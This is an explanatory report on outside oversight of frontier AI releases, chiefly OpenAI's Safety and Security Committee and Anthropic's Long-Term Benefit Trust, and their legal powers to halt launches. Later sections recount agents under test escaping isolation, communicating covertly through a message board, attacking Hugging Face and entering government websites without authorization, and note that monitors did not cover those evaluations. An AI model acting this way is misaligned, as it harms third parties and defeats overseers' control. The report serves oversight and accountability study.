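# Outside directors and trustees with power over AI model releases

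## What does it mean for an outsider to have power over a release?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what any developer can build. At most companies that build such models, managers decide when to release a new one, and they answer to a board of directors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have each added people from outside management to this chain of authority. At OpenAI, they sit on the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that can halt a release. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, they are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect and can remove a majority of the company's directors.

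Both arrangements are recent. OpenAI formed its committee in May 2024. In October 2025 it moved its business into a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority a condition of not opposing the change. They did so in the restructuring agreements, which are a memorandum from California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. Anthropic wrote a forerunner of the Trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the finished version in 2023. The company has since gone public, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the November 2026 share sales. Trustees and committee members now oversee companies that have a lot at stake in each launch.

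### From training to release

The first stage is training, in which the developer feeds the model very large amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, over weeks or months. Nobody fully knows what the model can do until the run is well advanced. Stopping a release at this point means pausing the run, as OpenAI did in September 2026 after disclosing that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had entered government websites without authorization. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

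Testing overlaps with the later part of training. Staff and invited outsiders measure whether the model can, for example, find and exploit weaknesses in software, and whether it stays within its instructions. Someone can stop a test or demand more tests, and the choice matters because a test can itself do damage. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has reconstructed the preceding weeks. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server, and on July 7, after a patch, the company resumed its cyber evaluations. Employees made those decisions, and the harm did not depend on customers having the model.

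An overseer whose authority begins at release has no power over internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release. Staff may use the model to write code or run experiments without the public knowing about it. Whether a safety rule covers internal deployment depends on its wording. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs, does cover it. Not For Private Gain points out that the company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to comply with Californian and European rules, applies mostly to models that outsiders can use.

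The company then compares the test results with its own policy and decides whether and how to release the model. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic may delay a model, restrict who gets it, or withhold it from general use. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

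Releasing a model makes it available to customers or the public. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can partly undo the release later by restricting or withdrawing access. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because anyone may have kept a copy.

### Who ordinarily decides

Anthropic explained when it announced the Trust that stockholders elect a corporation's directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive hires the managers. Management normally makes decisions about particular products. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to the risks of its models, follows that pattern. Sharma writes that under the policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it.

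A **board committee** is a smaller group of directors that the full board assigns to a particular subject. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is also a board committee, but it belongs to the nonprofit's board.

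A **nonprofit parent** is an organisation without owners that controls a business. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, holds a special class of shares in OpenAI Group. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps those shares, and it can also remove them.

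OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both **public benefit corporations**, whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing Elon Musk's high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter aims to free directors from that constraint. It lets them put safety ahead of money but gives the public no vote and no right to sue, a gap that Anthropic said it built the Trust to fill. OpenAI Group has a stricter rule for safety and security, on which its directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns.

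Trustees ordinarily hold property for the benefit of particular people, but in a **purpose trust** they hold it to further an aim. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how they applied this form as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The Trust's property is Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which carries the right to elect directors. Anthropic picked the original trustees, and the trustees pick their successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do.

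A **non-voting observer** attends board meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs OpenAI's committee, has this status on the OpenAI Group board. The memorandum entitles him to everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on safety and security. He can listen and argue at Group board meetings, but his authority over releases comes from his seat at the Foundation.

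### Five grades of power

An overseer's power over a release can range from a right to comment on it to a right to refuse it, and the press often calls all of these powers "oversight". Most cases fall into one of five grades of power.

The weakest power an outsider can have is the power to **advise**. The advisory body gives its view, and the decision-maker may ignore it. OpenAI's committee was advisory at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose projects it would examine.

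A body has the power to **be consulted** when the decision-maker must ask it before acting. Anthropic's management holds this power over the Trust. Morley and his co-authors write that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. The trustees then make the appointment themselves. Consultation guarantees that the body hears about a plan while there is still time to change it, which an adviser can't count on.

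A body with the power to **object** can oppose an action that will otherwise go ahead. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, had this power over OpenAI's restructuring. Her office reviewed the plan for a year and declined to object only after OpenAI had made a list of commitments, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out. The weakness of this power is that the action proceeds if the objector does nothing. An objector has to learn of the plan and react before it takes effect, so such powers usually come with a notice period. For instance, the OpenAI Foundation must notify California's Attorney General at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group.

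A body with the power to **approve** can block an action by staying silent, because the action may not go ahead until the body agrees. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to rewrite its public benefit mission or to sell a material part of its assets. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also has this power on paper, because the California memorandum promises it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

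Finally, a body may **appoint or remove** the people who decide. Ordinary stockholders have this power over directors, but they don't vote on products. Anthropic's Trust has this power too, along with a narrow right of approval over risk reports that rely heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already pose much of the danger. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Trust had elected Liddell, Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board by October 2026.

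The five kinds of power are not ranked so that each includes the ones below it. A body that appoints directors can reshape a company over some years and still be unable to stop a launch planned for next week. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* illustrates this with Anthropic, whose Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and those directors would then have to win a board vote. A committee with a right of approval can block a launch but can't, on its own authority, remove the managers who will propose the next one.

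### Three senses of "outside"

In the loosest sense, an outside member is a person who sits on an oversight body but is not an employee or manager of the developer. People also use "outside" for someone with no financial stake in the company, or for someone with no seat on its board. A person can easily meet one of these tests and fail another.

A common example is an investors' representative on a company's board, who need not work for the company but has a reason to care about its share price. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reported that in November 2025 all three of Kolter's colleagues on the OpenAI committee also sat on the OpenAI Group board. One of them was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran US Cyber Command. None of the three was an employee, but as committee members they were checking the work of a company they also helped to direct.

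The financial test is harder to apply than it looks, because a director can have financial ties to a company without owning its shares. Not For Private Gain objects to David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI added to both of its boards, because each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The California memorandum requires that most OpenAI Group directors be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but it lets the OpenAI Group board decide who qualifies. Anthropic went further with its trustees, who hold their power from outside the board and whose terms are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

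Paul Christiano's career shows how much the three tests leave out. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the OpenAI Group board, which makes him an outsider in a sense that most of his colleagues on the committee were not. Yet he led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) from 2017 to 2021, and he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He is probably both too close to the companies and one of the few people able to follow what their engineers tell him. An overseer with no history in the field would depend more heavily on management to explain the test results.

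### Capability jumps

In a capability jump, what a developer's best model can do rises within weeks by much more than its recent trend. The speed of oversight then matters because outside members mostly have other jobs and learn about models from briefings, and their last briefing describes a weaker system. The safeguards may also be out of date. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI rated its Astra model critical for cyber capability before updating the Preparedness Framework to specify the safeguards such a model needs. Managers, meanwhile, can put the new model to work internally within days. If the outside body can only object, a slow response lets the plan proceed. A right of approval holds up the release while members catch up, but it doesn't restrict internal use unless it covers that stage too.

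## What can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop?

The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own risk rules. OpenAI has agreed to this in writing with two state attorneys general. It is less clear whether the committee can also stop a training run or internal use of a new model, because that depends on a contract and a board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

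### From advice to a veto

The committee that OpenAI's board formed on May 28, 2024 could not stop anything. It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and would then make recommendations to the board. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it. The other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI added five senior employees, including its chief scientist and its head of security. After Nakasone joined in June, the committee had ten members, of whom five sat on the board and six, including Altman, worked for the company.

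That review led to a more independent committee. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 16, 2024), OpenAI named Kolter as chair and kept only D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman from the earlier group. Managers would brief the new committee on the safety tests of each major model, and the committee would approve the company's safety framework. It would also, "along with the full board", have authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. OpenAI did not explain whether the committee could do this alone. If it needed the board's agreement, Altman, as a board member, had a vote on the delay.

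The announcement was a summary, and the committee's legal authority came from a written consent dated one day earlier. A written consent is a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting.

At that time the nonprofit still managed the whole business, so a committee of its board could give the managers orders. The October 2025 restructuring made OpenAI Group a separate company with its own board, and a committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over another's managers. The attorneys general therefore had OpenAI keep the committee at the Foundation and restore its authority over the company by contract.

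### The restructuring agreements, clause by clause

Paragraphs 8 to 11 and 14 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) deal directly with the committee. Not For Private Gain has matched them to paragraphs 6 to 9 and 12 of the Delaware statement, which cover the same topics.

Paragraph 8 (Delaware 6) contains the mission-only duty that binds OpenAI Group's directors on safety and security. The duty is stronger than a policy because it is in the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, and Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law allows a certificate to change how a board's powers work. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the provision is in Article III of the certificate. Under paragraph 7 of the California memorandum, the company can't amend that article without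 the Foundation's written approval.

The duty also covers "all actions and decisions" of committee members acting in that role. Not For Private Gain treats this as part of the definition of a safety and security issue. On that reading, the committee partly sets its own jurisdiction, because the Group's directors can't cite revenue as a reason against anything it has decided. A company lawyer could reply that members who go beyond the committee's mandate are no longer acting as committee members, so the dispute would depend on what the mandate covers.

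A director can still vote for an early launch if they sincerely believe it serves the mission, perhaps because it gives defenders time to patch their software. An outsider would struggle to prove that money had influenced the vote. The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI Group. It owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, and it holds a warrant that will bring it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed. On a plain reading, the members must ignore the warrant when they judge a release, because the Foundation is itself a stockholder, but they would still know about it.

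Under paragraph 9 (Delaware 7), the Foundation and OpenAI Group must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee also keeps the authorities in the 2024 written consent, including "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and its affiliates in model development and deployment.

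The words "effective" and "current practice" could matter a great deal in a dispute. "Effective" probably means that the right must work in practice, whatever its legal form, but it could also describe something short of formal approval, such as a power to object that managers have always respected. "Current practice" ties the right to what the committee did before October 2025, which OpenAI has described only in outline, as briefings on major releases and authority to delay them. If the committee had never approved a training run, managers could argue that the contract doesn't require them to seek its approval for one.

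The power to halt a release is in paragraph 11 (Delaware 9), and its wording is much firmer. The committee may "require mitigation measures", from extra monitoring or a smaller group of users up to a halt, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit release, so it doesn't have to show that the company broke its own rules. The paragraph sets no time limit on a halt and no standard of evidence, and it omits the 2024 phrase about the full board. It is less helpful once a model is on sale, because halting a release most naturally means preventing one. To have a model withdrawn, the committee would probably have to rely on its broader power to require mitigations.

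Paragraph 10 (Delaware 8) keeps the chair off the OpenAI Group board, and this will also apply to Kolter's successors. As an observer, the chair is entitled only to information that the Group's directors receive, so this paragraph gives the chair no right to hear about a problem that managers haven't told the directors about. Paragraph 13 could help, but only the Foundation's whole board can use it, not the committee. It requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees at no charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

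The Foundation's board can also change the committee's authority. Under paragraph 11, it must give California's Attorney General advance notice of any material change, but there is no minimum notice period and the Attorney General has no veto. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice before a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut to the Foundation's special shares or the move of a headquarters out of California, but not before a change to the committee's authority. Amendments to the approval contract must reach the Attorney General "promptly", which could mean after they are made, but any that materially change the committee's authority require advance notice.

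The attorneys general would have to rely on the courts. Only the nonprofit signed the California memorandum, so a claim under it would be against the Foundation, in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the Foundation would then have to enforce its own contract against OpenAI Group. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that both offices made their non-objection conditional on OpenAI meeting the conditions. The attorneys general also supervise the Foundation as a charity, and Not For Private Gain argues that they could therefore intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. To do that, they would need to know what the committee had decided and why, but the regular meetings under paragraph 18 are with senior staff of OpenAI Group and a different Foundation committee, which covers mission and strategy.

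### How far does "development and deployment" reach?

Development ordinarily includes training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, it trains and tests models in isolated environments. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and "overseen by" the committee. The company doesn't commit to getting the committee's agreement at any stage.

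The agreements leave unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. Its approval right covers the Group's safety and security actions in development as well as deployment, and its power to require mitigations isn't limited to launches, which suggests that it can. However, its task is to oversee "processes and practices", which suggests examining how the company trains models in general rather than approving each run, and the only remedy the attorneys general spelled out is a halt to a release. The committee could reasonably claim the power to pause a run, but it might have to argue the point with the company's lawyers first.

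The case that the committee's power covers internal deployment is stronger. The attorneys general wrote "deployment" without limiting it to customers, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already applied to internally deployed models at the time. Any safeguard the committee demanded for staff use would also fit the phrase "mitigation measures". The counter-argument is that "release" doesn't normally describe giving a model to one's own engineers.

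Government contracts are the hardest case. OpenAI struck a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed it. Signing a contract doesn't develop or deploy a model, but delivering a model to a military customer is a deployment, particularly if the customer gets different safeguards from everyone else. The committee could therefore plausibly set conditions on the delivery but have no say over whether OpenAI signs the contract. The mission-only duty is wider. It applies to safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", so the Group's directors might have to ignore the revenue from such a contract even where the committee has no right to approve it.

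The contract and the written consent would probably settle much of this. They might also show who must notify the committee and how early, whether a launch waits if the members don't reply, whether the chair can act alone between meetings, and whether the full Foundation board can overrule a halt. California's Attorney General should already have the contract. Not For Private Gain called for the written consent in November 2025 and for both documents in September 2026, when it noted that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the approval right, including whether it was still in force.

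### The Preparedness Framework's chain of decisions

OpenAI last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months before the restructuring. It covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The most serious level is "critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is critical in cybersecurity if it can discover new flaws in many kinds of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks, all without step-by-step human help.

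Under the framework, employees first test the model. Their results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own staff, which determines whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. Finally, the Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

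That order fits badly with a right of approval. Managers who follow only the framework can decide first and have the committee review the decision afterwards, but under the contract that the attorneys general required, they should wait for the committee's agreement. Not For Private Gain criticizes the framework for still not reflecting the split between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, or the committee's power to require mitigations and stop a deployment. An employee who consulted only the framework would have outdated information about who can stop a launch.

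The committee's members depend on tests done in the early steps of the chain. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the decision to Astra approaching the critical cyber threshold. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI rated Astra critical under the old text. It appears not to have published a new version by mid-November. The three newest items on its *Safety* page on November 10 concerned other subjects, and the November 18 post describes new practices, such as safety cases (structured, evidence-backed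 arguments that a system is safe enough to use), but does not present a revised framework. These practices may well be better than the ones they replace, but until OpenAI writes them into the framework, the committee has no published standard for judging a critical model.

Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, a separate document, a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level, and to work with third parties to run evaluations and stress-test its safeguards. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework omits the duty to stop and says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards.

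SB 53, California's AI safety law, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer fails to follow its own published framework. OpenAI could therefore be fined for breaking its newer framework, while the older one, which makes stronger promises, remains company policy. The committee's power to halt a release doesn't depend on the thresholds in either framework.

### Who sits on the committee

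The committee has five members, assuming that nobody has left since late 2025. OpenAI named four of them in September 2024, and the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of the fifth, Christiano, in September 2026.

| Member | Other roles | Place on the OpenAI Group board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon | Non-voting observer |
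| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; founded a national security institute at Vanderbilt University | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center; adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Non-voting observer |

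Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the Foundation's announcement contradicts this. His government post creates a conflict of interest because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself, as a government adviser, from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

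Three of the committee's five members also vote on the OpenAI Group board. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano could not halt a release over the objections of those three. In early September, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter sat on both boards. With Christiano, the overlap is nine of eleven. The nine include Altman, who helps oversee the company he runs as chief executive.

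OpenAI says in *Our structure* that it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance". Sharing directors can help, since a director who hears about a planned launch at the Group board can raise it at the committee, while a director with no business role might never hear of it. But directors who have approved a product schedule in one meeting may find it awkward to question it in the next. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the committee, so these ties are more of a concern for the board that appoints the committee's members than for the committee itself. Paragraph 21 of the memorandum requires shared directors to take annual training on their separate duties, which OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

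Some critics think the overlap defeats the arrangement. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he had seen no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's 2026 testimony that the committee had formally delayed two models weakens that claim with respect to releases. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation made a narrower point in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, describing the two organisations as tied "not just at the hips but at the ankles". OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked, for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), what would preserve the Foundation's independence.

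### Has OpenAI appointed the second nonprofit-only director?

The agreements require a second director to join the chair in serving only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. The Delaware Department of Justice summarised the condition as at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, staying off the OpenAI Group board, and Christiano's appointment seems to meet it.

Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum is harder to satisfy, because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). Christiano counts if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline. If it means a director when the parties signed in October 2025, he doesn't count, and one of the seven directors who then sat on both boards has to give up a seat at OpenAI Group. OpenAI's own description favours this stricter reading, since it says that a second Foundation director would "transition"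 to serving only on the Foundation's board. In its announcement, the Foundation mentions OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general but doesn't claim that the appointment fulfils this one.

The stricter reading would increase the committee's independence more if the director who moved were D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman, because three of the five members would then have no vote at OpenAI Group.

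### The annual report and a stock market listing

Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. The campaign Not For Private Gain expected the first by late October 2026, and OpenAI had published none when the campaign checked in early September. The agreements don't specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee. The campaign wants the report to explain how the company interprets "safety and security" and when the committee has required mitigations.

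It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. OpenAI submitted confidential paperwork for one in June 2026. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company had not decided on the timing. OpenAI's finance chief has since told employees to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner.

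Selling ordinary shares would not by itself remove any of the committee's powers, because none of them depends on who owns the stock. The approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and the power to halt a release comes from the Foundation's board and the agreements with the attorneys general. The Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, however, comes from a special class of stock, Class N. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or, except in some acquisitions, to create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board could decide to give up the Class N stock, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of OpenAI Group.

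Not For Private Gain reports that, under the certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any twelve months. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so removing a director over its opposition would take the votes of about nine-tenths of the other shares. Issuing new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake and lower that bar, giving new stockholders some influence over the directors. Stockholders could not remove anyone from the committee, because its members hold their seats through the Foundation. If they voted Nakasone off the Group board for supporting a delay, he would stay on the committee as another director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

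A listing would also raise the financial stakes of each launch date. Investors who lost money on a delay might sue, but the certificate forbids directors to consider stockholders' interests on safety and security, which should give the directors a good defence. An IPO might also resolve some of the open questions about the committee, because companies that sell shares to the public in the United States generally have to file their material contracts. The agreement that gives a committee of outsiders a veto over the company's main products would probably count as one.

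## Has OpenAI's committee used its power?

The committee has used its power over releases, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. On May 12, 2026, he testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. However, the worst harm of 2026 came during testing, and the committee's part in those events is much harder to establish.

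### Kolter's testimony

Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter from the trial transcript: "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that on many other occasions members had asked for information or more data before their final review, which had also held up the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported live on the trial, also have him saying there were two formal requests.

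When O'Brien (2025) asked the same question six months earlier for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Kolter refused to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He did say that the committee could request a delay until OpenAI had put certain safeguards in place, and that the restructuring agreements, signed the week before, largely confirmed authority it already had.

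His refusal doesn't help establish when the two delays happened. That matters because, if both came before the October 2025 restructuring, there may never have been a formal request under the contract the committee now relies on. Even then, the members could cite the delays as part of the "current practice" that the agreements preserve.

Kolter spoke of requesting a delay both in the interview and in court, although the California memorandum lets the committee *require* one. He may just have been polite about a power that everyone understood. But outsiders can't tell from his testimony whether OpenAI's managers thought they had received a request or an order.

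The remark about asking for more data may be better evidence than the formal delays. It suggests that the committee does a final review before a model is released and that OpenAI waits for it. If so, the company's practice is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which has managers decide first. Kolter's quoted words don't include the length of any delay, which could have lasted two days while an engineer reran a test, or two months.

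Kolter was under oath, and few people are in a better position to know. He also had reasons to present the committee as effective. He chairs it, and evidence that the nonprofit could still restrain the business probably helped OpenAI against Musk. Not For Private Gain, which was not written to flatter the company, accepts his testimony and calls it encouraging, but says the testimony lacks details about when and why the committee acted.

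At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not. He described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain treats this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the Foundation as an overseer. That may be too harsh, since the question was about research staff and a committee can oversee safety work without doing any. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body that can halt the company's releases.

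The committee depends on OpenAI's employees to tell it when something has gone wrong. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter told the court that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, in teams responsible for evaluations, dangerous capabilities, alignment and rules for model behavior. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had just begun communicating with one another through an internal message board on the day he testified. OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated.

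### What reached the committee before the Hugging Face attack?

Most of the dates below come from Not For Private Gain's reconstruction. The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's July 20 discovery come from the company's August 26 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents working on separate tasks start to share a message board | An OpenAI team notices the messages in May but doesn't understand their significance |
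| June 27 | Responders link suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation | The responders advise that nobody needs to stop the evaluation |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server | OpenAI staff rebuild it and wipe the message board as a side effect |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume after a patch | OpenAI employees |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has reported to the police | The public, though not yet the source of the attack |
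| July 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | OpenAI's investigators |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its responsibility | OpenAI says that the committee will oversee its investigation |

The committee appears only in the last row. Not For Private Gain says it doesn't know whether the members had any role in the earlier decisions, or whether anyone had told them about the previous failures to contain agents. The members may have known a good deal. They work in confidence, so a briefing in June would have left no public trace.

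There is reason to doubt that the committee heard about the problem. In May, the employees who saw the messages didn't understand them, so they had no concern to pass on. On June 27, the responders understood that an evaluation was causing the suspicious activity, but they judged that it could continue. A committee of outside members usually hears about the problems that staff consider serious, and the staff had decided that this one was not.

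When OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, agents had already crashed an internal server, and the company's responders had known for ten days that an evaluation was producing suspicious activity. Somebody had to weigh the value of more test results against the risk that the patch wouldn't hold. The committee oversees safety practices in model development, so it could reasonably have expected to hear about a decision like this. Not For Private Gain attributes the decision to the company without naming who made it.

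One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so someone at the company knew of the pattern. But even a well-briefed committee member could have misunderstood the safeguards. In March 2026, OpenAI had explained how it monitored its internal coding agents for misbehaviour, and a member who read that explanation might well have assumed that the monitors also covered the tests. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

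Managers couldn't have told the committee about the attack while it was happening, because they didn't know about it. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. A power to halt releases or a right to approve safety decisions doesn't help with an event that the company hasn't detected.

### The investigation and the letter

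OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation, though managers could have run it alone. On August 26, the company published its technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an independent report with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Outsiders know how many agents took part and what they did because of those reports. It is hard to tell how much of this openness came from the committee and how much from managers or staff.

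In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. A few days later, the three addressed an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies on the investigation in real time, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood.

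The letter contains a small piece of evidence that directors do hear from safety researchers. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives. He doesn't say which directors, so it is unclear whether any of them sat on the committee.

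The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its models and staff. They also asked it not to go ahead with developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They feared that the firings would make former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the committee would also have a harder time doing its job, since its members can't ask for data about a problem that employees are afraid to mention.

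OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a note that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to judge the dismissals. The researchers had put the matter to the committee, but management replied publicly.

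### The pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its work three times in the two months after it disclosed the attack. On August 7, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On August 18, it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. That pause lasted two weeks and covered the runs that prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

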